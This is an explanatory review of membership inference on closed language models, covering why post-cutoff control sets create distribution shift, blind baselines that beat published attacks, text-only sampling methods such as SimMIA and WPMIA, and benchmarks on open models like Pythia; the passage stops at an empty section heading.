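# Matched controls for black-box experiments on closed AI models

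## What a control must do when the training data are hidden

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, which many developers keep secret. A *closed model* has weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and training data that are not public, and outsiders can use it only through an app or an application programming interface (API). Publishers want to know whether such a model learned from their work. Researchers who run benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, want to know whether the developer trained on the questions, because a high score may then reflect recall. Both groups need *membership inference*, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Texts in the training data are called *members*, and all others are *non-members*.

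Suppose a newspaper suspects that a company trained a closed model on its archive. An investigator pastes in the first half of a 2021 article, and the model produces the second half almost word for word. She then asks whether the archive was in the training data, and the model answers yes. Neither result means much until she knows how often it would occur with a model whose developer never used the archive. The "yes" is generated text, and the model might answer the same way just as readily if asked about a newspaper that never existed.

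The completion has a similar problem, although it looks like stronger evidence. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected the 50-token openings of training documents that each model could finish exactly from the first 25 tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) They then deleted those sequences from the data and trained again, and the new models still completed up to 40% of them. For every such sequence they looked up, they found near-duplicates that the deletion had missed. A much harsher filter, which removed any window sharing five consecutive tokens with a target, cut the share to about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. So a completed article is fair evidence that something close to it was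 in the training data, but weaker evidence about the archive, since other sites reprint and quote newspaper articles.

A model's general knowledge of what a text says is even weaker evidence that it was trained on that text. *Position* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) discusses a lawsuit against OpenAI in which authors cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books. A model could write such a summary from a book's Wikipedia page and other web pages about it.

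### What training leaves behind, and who can see it

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token that really follows gets more probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text x of n tokens t₁ … tₙ it is

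L(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁), summed over k = 1 … n,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the true token. A model that gives every true token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39, in units called nats; at one half the loss is about 0.69. Because training lowers this very number on the training texts, a text that the model has seen should have a lower loss than a comparable text that it has not. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, calls that intuition sound and adds that the tests built on it have not worked well.

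Training on a document once has little effect on a model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted thousands of documents into a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Inserting a new document once raised the log-probability of its text by an average of 0.022 nats per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable.

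*Post-training* follows pretraining and turns the text predictor into an assistant. For OLMo 2, it consists of fine-tuning on example answers, then optimisation on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Banaei and colleagues ran all three stages on their model and 89% of the average effect remained, so post-training does not erase the trace, at least in a small model.

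An outsider needs token probabilities to compute a loss. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, sort tests by the access they require: some need the weights, some need the probabilities, and a few need only generated text. Outsiders increasingly get only the last of these, *text-only access*. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires requests to omit log probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack. Some smaller models in the family have it, but the field that the guide names covers output text, whereas a loss on a newspaper article needs the probabilities of the journalist's words. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the request field for log probabilities as "Ignored" and the response field as always empty, so code written for OpenAI's interface gets no log probabilities from Claude models. On Google's developer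 forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* why newer Gemini models had stopped returning log probabilities, and the reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer do so.

An investigator who can see only a model's text output can still compute a membership score. The method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) gives the model the opening of a text, usually with an instruction to reconstruct the rest, then samples several completions and measures how similar each is to the real continuation. Higher similarity counts as evidence that the text was in the training data. This score is a rougher measure than the loss, and the investigator still has to estimate what it would have been if the model had not been trained on the text.

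### The missing counterfactual

The ideal comparison is with the same model, trained by the same procedure on the same data minus the article. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in terms of causal inference. Y(1) is the article's score if the training data include it, and Y(0) is its score if they do not. The effect of inclusion is Y(1) − Y(0). Since the developer trained the model once, only one of the two scores exists, and nobody can compute the difference for a single text. A *control* is the comparison material or model that the investigator uses in place of the missing score. For the newspaper, she needs a substitute for Y(0), the score the 2021 article would get from a model that was not trained on it.

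Banaei and colleagues built a nearly exact matched control for one open model. The Allen Institute had released the checkpoint and the data order for a 50-billion-token training stage. The team reran that stage in the same order, but replaced the data at 0.2% of the positions with its own documents. The institute's original model, trained without those documents, served as the twin. The team also ranked four options for comparison, from no comparison model to the twin, by how much an outsider would need to have, and noted that no real outsider has the twin.

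Average effects are easier to estimate than individual effects, provided that chance decides which texts enter the training data. Even and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the first, a researcher retrains the model many times and flips a coin each time to decide whether to include a text, which amounts to a randomised trial. In the second, she trains once on a random subset of candidate texts. This is still randomised, but each included text changes the model and so affects the scores of the others. In the third, she takes a finished model and compares texts she believes were in the training data with texts she believes were not. Anyone studying a closed model after release is normally in this third situation, which they class as an observational study because inclusion was not randomised. Whatever decided which texts entered the training data may also have influenced their scores.

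### The test and its error rates

Most work on the subject treats membership as a hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model without x. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is vague, because it doesn't specify whether the training set could contain a near-copy of x. To make it precise, they imagine that the developer has collected a dataset D containing x and flips a fair coin to decide whether to remove x before training. The rest of D, including any near-copies of x, is the same either way.

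The investigator picks a statistic T(f, x), such as the loss of model f on x, and a range S of values that she will take as proof. Two probabilities describe how good the test is:

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S] when f comes from training on D without x

TPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S] when f comes from training on D with x

The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the chance of accusing a developer who left the text out. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the chance of catching one who used it. In practice researchers usually estimate both as shares of a set of texts. Take ten newspaper articles with these invented losses:

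| Articles | Losses |
|---|---|
| Five members | 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 2.9, 3.3 |
| Five non-members | 2.0, 2.6, 2.8, 3.1, 3.5 |

If the investigator calls everything with a loss below 2.5 a member, she catches three of the five members (TPR 60%) and wrongly flags one of the five non-members (FPR 20%). Lowering the threshold to 1.9 removes the false alarm, but she then catches only one of the five members. The *AUC* summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect separation. The member has the lower loss in 16 of the table's 25 pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is 0.64.

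A test can have a respectable AUC and still be useless for accusations. Banaei and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.767 by using their twin, a comparison model that no outsider can have. At an FPR of 1%, with one threshold for all kinds of document, the same test caught 3.8% of the members. Among 1,000 documents of which 100 are members, a test with those rates would flag about four members and nine non-members, so most of its accusations would be false. For claims about a single article, the TPR at a low FPR is the relevant measure.

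### Why nobody outside can measure the false positive rate

The table measures a different quantity from the one in the formula. The formula holds the article x fixed and takes the probability over models, which is how often the loss on x would be suspiciously low if models were trained repeatedly without it. The table holds the model fixed and counts over articles. Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot measure the first quantity for a closed model, because they know neither the training data nor the full procedure, and even with both they would have to pay to train new large models. Outsiders can measure the second quantity, but it is not guaranteed to match the first.

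Their "bad model" example shows how far the measured false positive rate (FPR) can be from the true one. Suppose that when the developer trains without x, the loss on x is 0 in half of training runs and 1 in the other half, by chance. The loss on every other text outside the training data is always 1. The investigator accuses the developer of training on x if the loss on x is below 0.5. She checks this method on known non-members, which all have a loss of 1, so her measured FPR is 0. The true FPR for x is 1/2. Testing more non-members would not reveal the error, because only x's loss varies between training runs and she has only one model to examine.

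No real loss behaves like a coin, but milder versions of the problem are easy to imagine. For example, one web crawl might pick up a forum thread that quotes the article at length, while another misses it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership inference on ordinary texts cannot prove that a model was trained on them. They allow exceptions, such as a target drawn at random from a known set before publication, because the error rate can then be calculated from the draw.

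Even and colleagues are more hopeful about finished models, though for a different quantity. They estimate average effects over many texts and correct for measured differences between members and non-members. Apart from how it handles interference between texts, the correction rests on two assumptions. Among texts with the same measured features, membership must be as good as random, and every text must have had some chance of being in either group. An outsider who cannot see how the developer chose the data cannot directly check the first assumption. The second fails if date is one of the measured features and the control set comes from after the *training cutoff*, the date after which, by the developer's account, no training data were collected, because those texts had no chance of being members. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to estimate. A careful average over an archive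 may be defensible where a verdict on one article is not, though even the average depends on how similar the two sets are.

### How the two sets come to differ

Researchers call a systematic difference between two sets of texts a *distribution shift*. Date is the most obvious source. If the newspaper compares its 2021 articles with articles from after the cutoff, the later ones mention people and events that could not be in the training data, and the model's loss on them is higher for that reason alone. Meeus and colleagues examined the sets that earlier studies had used and found that in excerpts from Wikipedia pages about events, the years in the text revealed which set an excerpt came from. Removing dates does not remove the drift in topics. Abstracts of scientific papers rarely contain a year, yet newer ones used words such as "github" and "training" more often.

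How a set was assembled can matter as much as its age. One earlier study compared books uploaded to Project Gutenberg, a free online library, before and after a model's release. Both groups were limited to books first published between 1850 and 1910, but they still differed because the site had changed the template text in its files. Even after Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the later uploads had less old-fashioned formatting and fewer racial slurs. Word counts alone, with no queries to the model, were enough to tell such sets apart.

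The style of the control text directly affects the scores. Nik Khah tested one detector on twelve famous lines of literature and oratory, first against copies of such lines with a word or two changed and then against newly composed prose. With the same famous lines and the same model, the change of control raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.94. The sets are tiny, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

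Length and difficulty affect a text's loss whether or not the text was in the training data. The model predicts the first words of a text with almost no context, so a short excerpt tends to have a higher average loss than a long one from the same article. A stock-market report in set phrases will have a lower loss than a poem. Fame is harder to control for, because famous texts are both easy to predict and widely copied. Nik Khah counted exact copies of sentences in the published training data of two model families. Above roughly a thousand copies, the sentences common in one collection were famous and also common in the other, so there was no way to separate the effect of exposure from that of fame.

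Discarding non-members that overlap heavily with the training data can also introduce a shift. Meeus and colleagues found so much overlap in GitHub code that the files left over were mostly outliers. But if near-copies are left in, standard audits do not distinguish the inclusion of one exact record from exposure to the wider family of similar content, according to *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026).

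These differences can also hide an effect. Thirteen of the non-members in one of Nik Khah's sets were ordinary sentences from the same novels as the members, with no exact copy in the indexed training data. Their typical loss was lower than the members', and leaving them out raised every AUC on that set by about 0.03. A newspaper that chose formulaic wire copy as its control could likewise fail to detect that the developer had used its archive.

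## Comparing text from before and after a cutoff

Text published after a model's training cutoff is the easiest control set to obtain. The developer cannot have trained on text that did not yet exist, so the investigator gets non-members (texts outside the training data) without seeing the training data. Researchers call such a set a *temporal holdout*. For likely members, the investigator takes older text from a source that most developers use, such as Wikipedia, and compares the model's scores on the two groups. From 2023 onwards, many researchers developed and ranked their membership tests on such splits. Later audits showed that a simple program could separate the same texts at least as well as those tests without querying a model.

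### WikiMIA, BookMIA and Min-K% Prob

In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) made the date split that later work copied. Their WikiMIA dataset consists of short excerpts from Wikipedia pages about events. Pages from before 1 January 2017 count as members and pages from after 1 January 2023 as non-members, so the dataset suits any model whose training fell between those dates. A companion dataset, BookMIA, contains 512-token passages from books. Its members come from books in the Books3 collection that GPT-3 was known to have memorised, and its non-members come from books first published in 2023 or later. Memorised books are likely to be famous, so the two halves of BookMIA probably differ in fame as well as date.

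The same paper introduced a score, Min-K% Prob, and tested it on these sets. Shi and colleagues reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. The score therefore ignores most of the text. Let E be the K% of tokens in x to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, and |E| their number. Then

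Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/|E|) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens tᵢ in E.

At K = 100 this is just the loss with its sign reversed. Take a ten-token excerpt with K at 20, so that only the two least probable tokens count. If the model gave them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, the score is −3.80; if it gave them 0.10 and 0.20, the score is −1.96. The higher score points to membership. (Anyone who looks up the formula in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the score to its own test data, will find the decision rule printed the wrong way round.)

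Min-K% Prob needs no knowledge of the training data and no *reference model*, a second model used to measure how predictable a text is in general. On WikiMIA it beat the strongest earlier method by 7.4% in AUC. Meeus and colleagues quote AUCs of 0.74 on WikiMIA for Meta's LLaMA-30B and 0.88 on BookMIA for GPT-3. Shi and colleagues concluded from their work on books that there was strong evidence that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on copyrighted books from Books3.

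Like the loss, this score responds to differences in date. Zhang and colleagues print typical excerpts from the two sides of such a split. One from the newer side concerns the Chinese high-altitude balloon of early 2023, and one from the older side concerns Hurricane Ana, which threatened Hawaii in 2014. A model trained in 2021 could have learned about the hurricane from any news site, but not about the balloon. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), the score also tends to label unseen text as training data when the text consists of common words.

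### Sorting the texts without a model

According to Meeus and colleagues, the first warning came from Duan and colleagues, who noticed in 2024 that membership tests, usually called attacks in this literature, did better the later the non-members had been written. Two teams then released audits within a week of each other. Both used a *blind baseline*, a classifier that tries to separate members from non-members without querying the model. If the two groups came from the same distribution, the classifier could do no better than an AUC of 0.5, so any score above that measures the distribution shift.

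Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, used three blind methods, which don't query a model. The crudest uses a short program to extract every date from a text and classify the text as a member if the latest date falls before some threshold. This works because people seldom mention specific future dates, but it fails on new texts that discuss only the distant past. On WikiMIA, it identified 52.3% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%. The best published attack, a refinement of Min-K% Prob that queried a model, identified 43.2%.

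The bag-of-words method fits a classifier to the words that occur in each text, ignoring their order. With enough words, some combination will separate any two sets by chance, so Das and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of the texts and tested it on the other 20%. It correctly identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at the same FPR.

The third method, greedy rare-word selection, suits cases where non-members must rarely be mistaken for members. For every sequence of one to five words, the program computes the shares of members and non-members that contain it. It then picks sequences one at a time, starting with the highest ratio of member share to non-member share. A held-out text counts as a member if it contains any of the chosen sequences.

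Das and colleagues applied these methods to eight published sets. Duan and colleagues built two of them, Temporal Wiki and Temporal arXiv, to demonstrate the problem (arXiv is an online archive of scientific papers). Two others are LAION-MI, which contains captioned images, and Gutenberg, which contains the Project Gutenberg books described earlier.

| Set | Measure | Best attack on a model | Blind baseline | Blind method |
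|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% | Bag of words |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 | Bag of words |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 | Greedy |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 | Bag of words |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% | Dates |
| arXiv, one month against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% | Greedy |
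| LAION-MI | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% | Greedy |
| Gutenberg | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% | Greedy |

Some of the clues were trivial. In the fifth row, the members are all the arXiv papers in a training collection, and the non-members are papers from the month after it closed. A paper that cites nothing from 2022 or later is almost certainly old, and that rule alone identified 10.6% of the members with no false positives. For the Gutenberg books, one clue was that the site's links to its web versions had changed from ending in ".htm" to ending in ".html". When Das and colleagues ignored formatting and used only the text of the books, the blind TPR fell from 55.1% to 16.6%, slightly below the best attack's.

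Das and colleagues say that the attacks perform "worse than chance", which is a little strong. Their classifiers learned from labelled members and non-members, while a score like Min-K% Prob gets no such training, so the comparison favours the classifiers. On BookMIA, part of the blind result came from recognising particular authors. When no author appeared in both the training and the test portion, the AUC dropped from 0.914 to 0.803, below the best attack's 0.880. The attacks' figures are still hard to interpret, because if the words of a text reveal its group, nobody can tell how much of an attack's success comes from the model having trained on it. Meeus and colleagues found that the same attacks scored close to 0.5 on random splits of open models' training data, where no such clue exists.

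Their own audit tested six datasets with a random forest of 500 very shallow decision trees, using only word counts. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA. The most informative words in BookMIA were fragments such as "didn" and "hadn", because contractions were written differently in the newer and older books. On the Gutenberg books, the classifier scored 0.997 with the full text and 0.89 with the first and last tenth of each book removed. The published attack on those books had scored 0.86. On scientific papers, the classifier scored 0.69 and the published attack 0.68. The differences between older and newer text were weakest in Stack Exchange posts (0.61) and paper abstracts (0.60).

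Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new attacks, the latest from September 2024, whose inventors had already tested them on sets collected in this way. Other researchers had used the sets to judge whether watermarks protect text from detection, or whether a developer had made a model "unlearn" something. A privacy measure that appears to defeat an attack on WikiMIA may only have made it harder for the attack to distinguish 2016 text from 2023 text.

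### Narrower windows and matched sets

If the gap in time causes the problem, one solution is to shrink it. Economists studying a welfare programme with an income limit can compare households just below the limit with households just above it, since the two groups are otherwise much alike. Meeus and colleagues applied this technique, called regression discontinuity, to dates. They used OpenLLaMA, an open model whose public training collection ends in early 2023, and took arXiv papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. Their blind classifier's score fell from 0.69 on the original papers to 0.534, and the attacks on the model also fell close to chance.

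Das and colleagues rebuilt this one-month window and still found words that hinted at a paper's date. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released on 14 March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a string associated with a computer-vision conference whose deadline fell on 8 March. Such words identify non-members. Words that identify members were weaker clues, but a greedy selection of them (including "pre-registered" and "speaker-dependent") gave a blind TPR of 2.7% at an FPR of 1%, against 2.5% for the best attack. These figures are too close to rank the two, and both are near the 1% that guessing would give. The narrow window therefore removed most of the shift, but no attack clearly worked on it, which suggests that much of the earlier success had come from the shift.

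Zhang and colleagues point out a further weakness of the window when the model is closed. A cutoff shows outsiders only when the newest data were collected, and a developer may have gathered different sources at different times. Suppose the company in the newspaper's case copied the archive in 2022 and finished collecting other data in April 2023. The investigator who tests articles from March 2023 will find nothing, because none of them were in the training data, although thousands of older articles were. Zhang and colleagues add that the texts a model is most likely to have memorised appeared long before the cutoff, since other sites have had time to copy them. The articles in the window are therefore the least likely to show an effect.

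The stated cutoff can also be too early, if the developer added some later data. Both errors make the two groups more alike than their labels suggest. If topics stay stable across the window, the investigator is then more likely to miss real use of the text in training than to find use that did not happen, so a null result is weak evidence that the text was not used. The design also needs a source that publishes a lot around the cutoff. ArXiv adds more than 10,000 papers a month, but Meeus and colleagues doubt that the design would work for something like crime novels.

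Another kind of repair keeps the original sources and selects texts until the groups match. In LAION-MI, for example, the members are images and English captions from LAION, a public training collection for image models. The non-members come from a multilingual collection gathered from the web in a similar way. They were passed through LAION's filter for image quality, and their captions were machine-translated into English. A classifier was then trained to tell the two groups of captions apart, and a subset on which it performed poorly was kept. A plot confirmed that the two groups overlapped.

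The groups matched on average, but Das and colleagues looked at the rare cases. A few of the original captions contained a Cyrillic letter or a non-breaking space, which web pages use to keep words on the same line. The translation program hardly ever produced such characters. The non-breaking space appeared in 0.30% of the member captions and in none of the others. Das and colleagues used many short character sequences like these to identify 8.9% of the members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best attack. Matching the groups on average does not prevent this, because the TPR at a low FPR depends entirely on the texts with the most extreme scores.

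A blind baseline can also miss a shift. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) ran blind classifiers on image collections, using features such as texture and ignoring the captions. On LAION-MI, their classifier caught 1.1% of the members at an FPR of 1%, which is no better than guessing, and they describe the set as mostly unaffected. But Das and colleagues had separated members from non-members in the same set using the captions. Although a high score proves that there is a shift, a score near chance does not rule one out, because a blind classifier finds only differences that its features capture.

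Another option is to accept the shift and require an attack to beat the blind baseline. Meeus and colleagues see two difficulties with this. On a set like WikiMIA, the baseline is nearly perfect, so even an attack that truly detected membership would have no room to outperform it. On a set where the baseline is low, a better classifier might raise it. Beating a weak baseline is therefore some evidence, but how strong depends on how hard somebody tried to build a good one.

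### The 2026 results on closed models

Date splits are still used, largely because there are few alternatives for closed models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* reports results on WikiMIA and its update, WikiMIA-24. According to the paper's footnotes, the update probably inherits the shift, but hardly any other benchmarks work for OpenAI's closed models.

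These sets also go out of date, because companies withdraw old models from their APIs and the replacements, which have later cutoffs, may have been trained on the texts used as non-members. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, found that WikiMIA-24, which runs to March 2024, no longer suited any available Gemini model, because the oldest one had a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. They replaced it with WikiMIA-25, whose members are Wikipedia events added from January 2015 to December 2016 and whose non-members are events from March to September 2025. This widened the gap between the groups from six years in the original WikiMIA to more than eight. The full set has between 529 and 875 pairs, depending on excerpt length, but to save money Yi and Li tested closed models on only 120 members and 120 non-members of 32 words each.

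The SimMIA method works with text-only access. A long sampled continuation soon diverges from the original, so SimMIA samples one word at a time. The investigator sends the true opening of the excerpt, instructs the model to return only the next token, and records the answer. She repeats this ten times, adds the true next word to the opening, and moves to the next position.

If the true next word is "council" and four of the ten answers are "council", the estimated probability is 0.4. With only ten samples, however, a word with a true probability of 2% will not appear about four times out of five. Yi and Li therefore give partial credit for related words. They use a separate language model to convert words into vectors, then compute the cosine c of the angle between the true word's vector and each answer's vector. The cosine is 1 for identical words and near 0 for unrelated ones. Each answer's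 credit is (c + 1)/2, and the word's score s is the average credit over the answers.

SimMIA then measures how much this score changes when other text comes first. The investigator puts seven known non-members, P, in front of the excerpt and samples everything again. For an excerpt of n words w₁ … wₙ,

SimMIA(x) = −(1/n) · Σ s(wᵢ | P, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) / s(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

summed over the words. If the scores fall to half on average, the result is −0.5; if they barely move, it is close to −1. Yi and Li observed that members lose more than non-members when unfamiliar text precedes them, so a higher value points to membership.

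Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, present WPMIA, which samples words in the same way but stays closer to the mathematics of the loss. An answer earns exp((c − 1)/τ), with τ set to 0.1 for this benchmark. An identical word earns 1, a word with a cosine of 0.9 earns 0.37, and an unrelated word earns almost nothing, whereas SimMIA would give it 0.5. The average over the answers serves as the estimated probability of the true word. Niu and colleagues take the logarithm of each estimate, with a tiny constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and average over the excerpt to get ℓ(x), an estimate of its log-probability per word. They compute this three times: for the excerpt alone, after a prefix N of seven non-members, and after a prefix M of seven members. The score is

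WPMIA(x) = [ℓ(x | N) − ℓ(x | M)] / ℓ(x).

Log-probabilities are negative, so the score is high when the excerpt is much easier to predict after members than after non-members. The sampling takes roughly 240,000 requests per model, which cost Niu and colleagues between $78 and $267. The table gives the AUC and the TPR at an FPR of 5% for three closed models from 2025. It includes results from a second run of SimMIA by Niu and colleagues.

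| Model | SimMIA, original run | SimMIA, second run | WPMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.757; 21.2% | 0.833; 37.2% | 0.910; 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754; 29.2% | 0.741; 28.5% | 0.782; 36.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.867; 51.3% | 0.605; 6.2% | 0.663; 22.1% |

WPMIA's average TPR over the three models is 42.0%. Its advantage over SimMIA is not uniform, since a simpler version of SimMIA that counts only exact matches caught 71.7% of the members for GPT-5-Chat in the original run. The 26-point AUC difference between the two runs of SimMIA on Claude Haiku 4.5 is more worrying. Small numbers may explain part of this difference. About 113 excerpts remain in each group after the prefix texts are set aside, so five or six non-members determine the threshold for a 5% FPR. Each word also has only ten samples.

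Neither paper reports a blind baseline on WikiMIA-25. The nearest available figure is for its predecessor, WikiMIA-24, whose recipe Yi and Li followed. Emelyanov and colleagues obtained a blind AUC of 0.999 on that set, where the best published attack had reached 0.998. WikiMIA-25 has a longer gap between its groups, and its excerpts are about dated events, so a word counter would very probably separate the groups just as easily. Other work from 2026 treats the problem as settled. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) states that high performance on benchmarks split by date probably reflects the shift, and *CheckMIABench* (2026) runs blind baselines on its own new splits before testing any attack on them.

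Neither SimMIA nor WPMIA looks for years in the text, so an easily separable set does not prove that they exploit the difference in dates, but their prefixes give them a way to exploit it. In a test on the original WikiMIA with the open model Pythia-6.9B, Yi and Li replaced the usual prefix of excerpts about events after January 2023 with other non-members. Ordinary Wikipedia text from a random split of an older training collection lowered the AUC from 0.701 to 0.513, below the 0.574 they got with no prefix. Yi and Li attribute the drop to a mismatch of domain and advise collecting prefixes from the same domain as the excerpts. The mismatch may contribute, since the substitutes were not event pages, but a simpler explanation is that several excerpts about 2023 make further text about 2023 more likely under the model, so non-members become easier to predict and members harder.

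WPMIA is even more exposed to differences in date, because it contrasts a prefix of old events with a prefix of new ones. On the same set and model, the AUC was 0.588 without prefixes and 0.848 with both. It fell to 0.487 when Niu and colleagues swapped three of the seven texts in each prefix. In this benchmark the date determines the membership label, so the drop could come from mixing dates rather than, as they conclude, from mislabelling the prefixes. An excerpt about 2016 should be easier to predict after other texts about 2015 and 2016, even for a model that never trained on any of them. Artificial prefixes still gave 0.753, so the method does not depend on the benchmark's own examples. However, the artificial "members" are descriptions of significant events that the model completed, so they too lean towards events it already knew about.

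Both papers also report success on MIMIR, a set derived from a random split, but they used a heavily filtered version. The audit by Meeus and colleagues had shown that the filter reintroduced a shift. The blind classifier, which uses word counts, scored 0.86 on this version's computer code, 0.80 on its mathematics problems and 0.54 on its general web pages. WPMIA also did much better on the first two categories than on the third, scoring 0.88, 0.95 and 0.57 for Pythia-6.9B.

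For GPT-5-Chat, the result therefore shows that 67.3% of the excerpts about events of 2015 and 2016 scored above a threshold that only about 5% of the excerpts about events of 2025 exceeded. The model evidently behaves differently on the two groups. OpenAI very probably trained it on those exact Wikipedia pages, given how widely developers use Wikipedia, but the model could also have learned of the events from other sources. Readers also can't use the table to rank the three companies by how much Wikipedia text their models retain, because the models may differ in how readily they follow an instruction to return a single word.

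The stated FPR applies to texts about 2025, but the newspaper needs the rate for 2021 articles that the company never used, which neither study measures. If the score depended only on the period a text describes, it would flag unused texts about 2016 as often as used ones, and the true FPR for texts about 2016 would be 67.3%.

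## Experiments on open models where membership is known

A few developers publish a model's weights together with its training data, and some also publish the order in which the data was used. Researchers can then look up whether a text was in the training data and compare the answer with the result of a membership test. If the test fails on an open model, they have no reason to trust it on a closed one, where nobody can check the result. Even a test that succeeds may fail on a closed model, since closed models are usually larger and give outsiders less to measure.

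Even when a model's training data is published, researchers still have to find controls, which are non-members that differ from the members only in exposure. Much of the progress since 2024 has been in methods for finding them.

### Random splits and saved checkpoints

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran an early large comparison in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They tested Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, papers, code and other text. Members came from the Pile's training portion and non-members from a test portion its creators had set aside, so the two groups covered the same sources and years.

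The team tried five scores. Two were the plain loss and Min-K% Prob. The other three corrected the loss for how predictable a text is even if the model hasn't trained on it, using a reference model, the text's compressed size, or the loss on slightly altered copies. On six of the seven sources, no score reached an AUC of 0.6 for any model size. On the seventh, GitHub code, the best AUC was 0.72. The team released its data and code as MIMIR, which became a standard benchmark.

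One of the two explanations Duan and colleagues offer for the low scores is that developers usually train on a document about once, in a collection so large that a single document has little effect on the model. On models that other researchers had trained for several epochs (passes through the data), the AUC rose with each additional pass.

The other explanation is that non-members overlap with the training data. In the average non-member from a collection of medical papers, 41% of the seven-word sequences also occurred somewhere in the training data, and for GitHub code the figure was 77%. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the AUC of Min-K% Prob on the medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792, although the model and the members were the same. The filter had introduced a distribution shift, and the team does not recommend it for benchmarks. The filtered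 versions of MIMIR discussed earlier have the same flaw.

The unfiltered split has a subtler flaw for the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data. Its training and test portions follow different distributions because the developers removed duplicates only from the training portion. *CheckMIABench* gives the example of two rare documents that duplicate each other. If both land in the training portion, deduplication deletes one of them, whereas both survive in the test portion.

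CheckMIABench avoids this by using the order of training. Pythia's developers shuffled the deduplicated data and saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. The benchmark uses the checkpoint at step 97,000 of 143,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data. Text used in training by then counts as a member and text not yet used counts as a non-member, so the shuffle alone determined membership. Blind classifiers trained on 4,000 texts from each group scored between 0.490 and 0.505 on another 1,000 from each, so they found no shift.

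Six attacks on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters then scored between 0.487 and 0.513. None scored significantly above 0.5. One attack, which needs the weights, identified 2.5% of the smallest model's members at a false positive rate of 1%, but at most 1.5% for any larger model.

This result rules out AUCs like the 0.74 that Min-K% Prob reached on a date split, at least for these models. Training could still leave a weak trace. With 1,000 texts on each side, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.013, so the benchmark could easily miss a true AUC of 0.52.

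### Attacks with many reference models

The scores themselves might also be too crude. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, tested this possibility with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest known. The attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection. For any text x, about half of these models have trained on x and the rest have not. The attacker fits one probability curve, p_in, to the losses on x from the models that trained on it, and another, p_out, to the losses from the models that did not. If s is the loss of the target model on x, the score is

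Λ(x) = p_in(s) / p_out(s),

and a value above 1 favours membership. LiRA thus holds the text fixed and varies the model, as the formal definition of the false positive rate requires and as no outsider can do for a closed model.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models in most attacks. When models made one pass over 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's was 0.553. Repetition raised the AUC for a 44-million-parameter model from 0.620 with one pass over all the data to 0.744 with two passes over half of it.

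The same team examined how stable individual decisions were when only the randomness of training changed. Even at modest false positive rates, many decisions were statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. A better score therefore recovers some of the evidence missed by scores that need less compute, but it does not make decisions about single texts reliable.

### One coin flip per pair of documents

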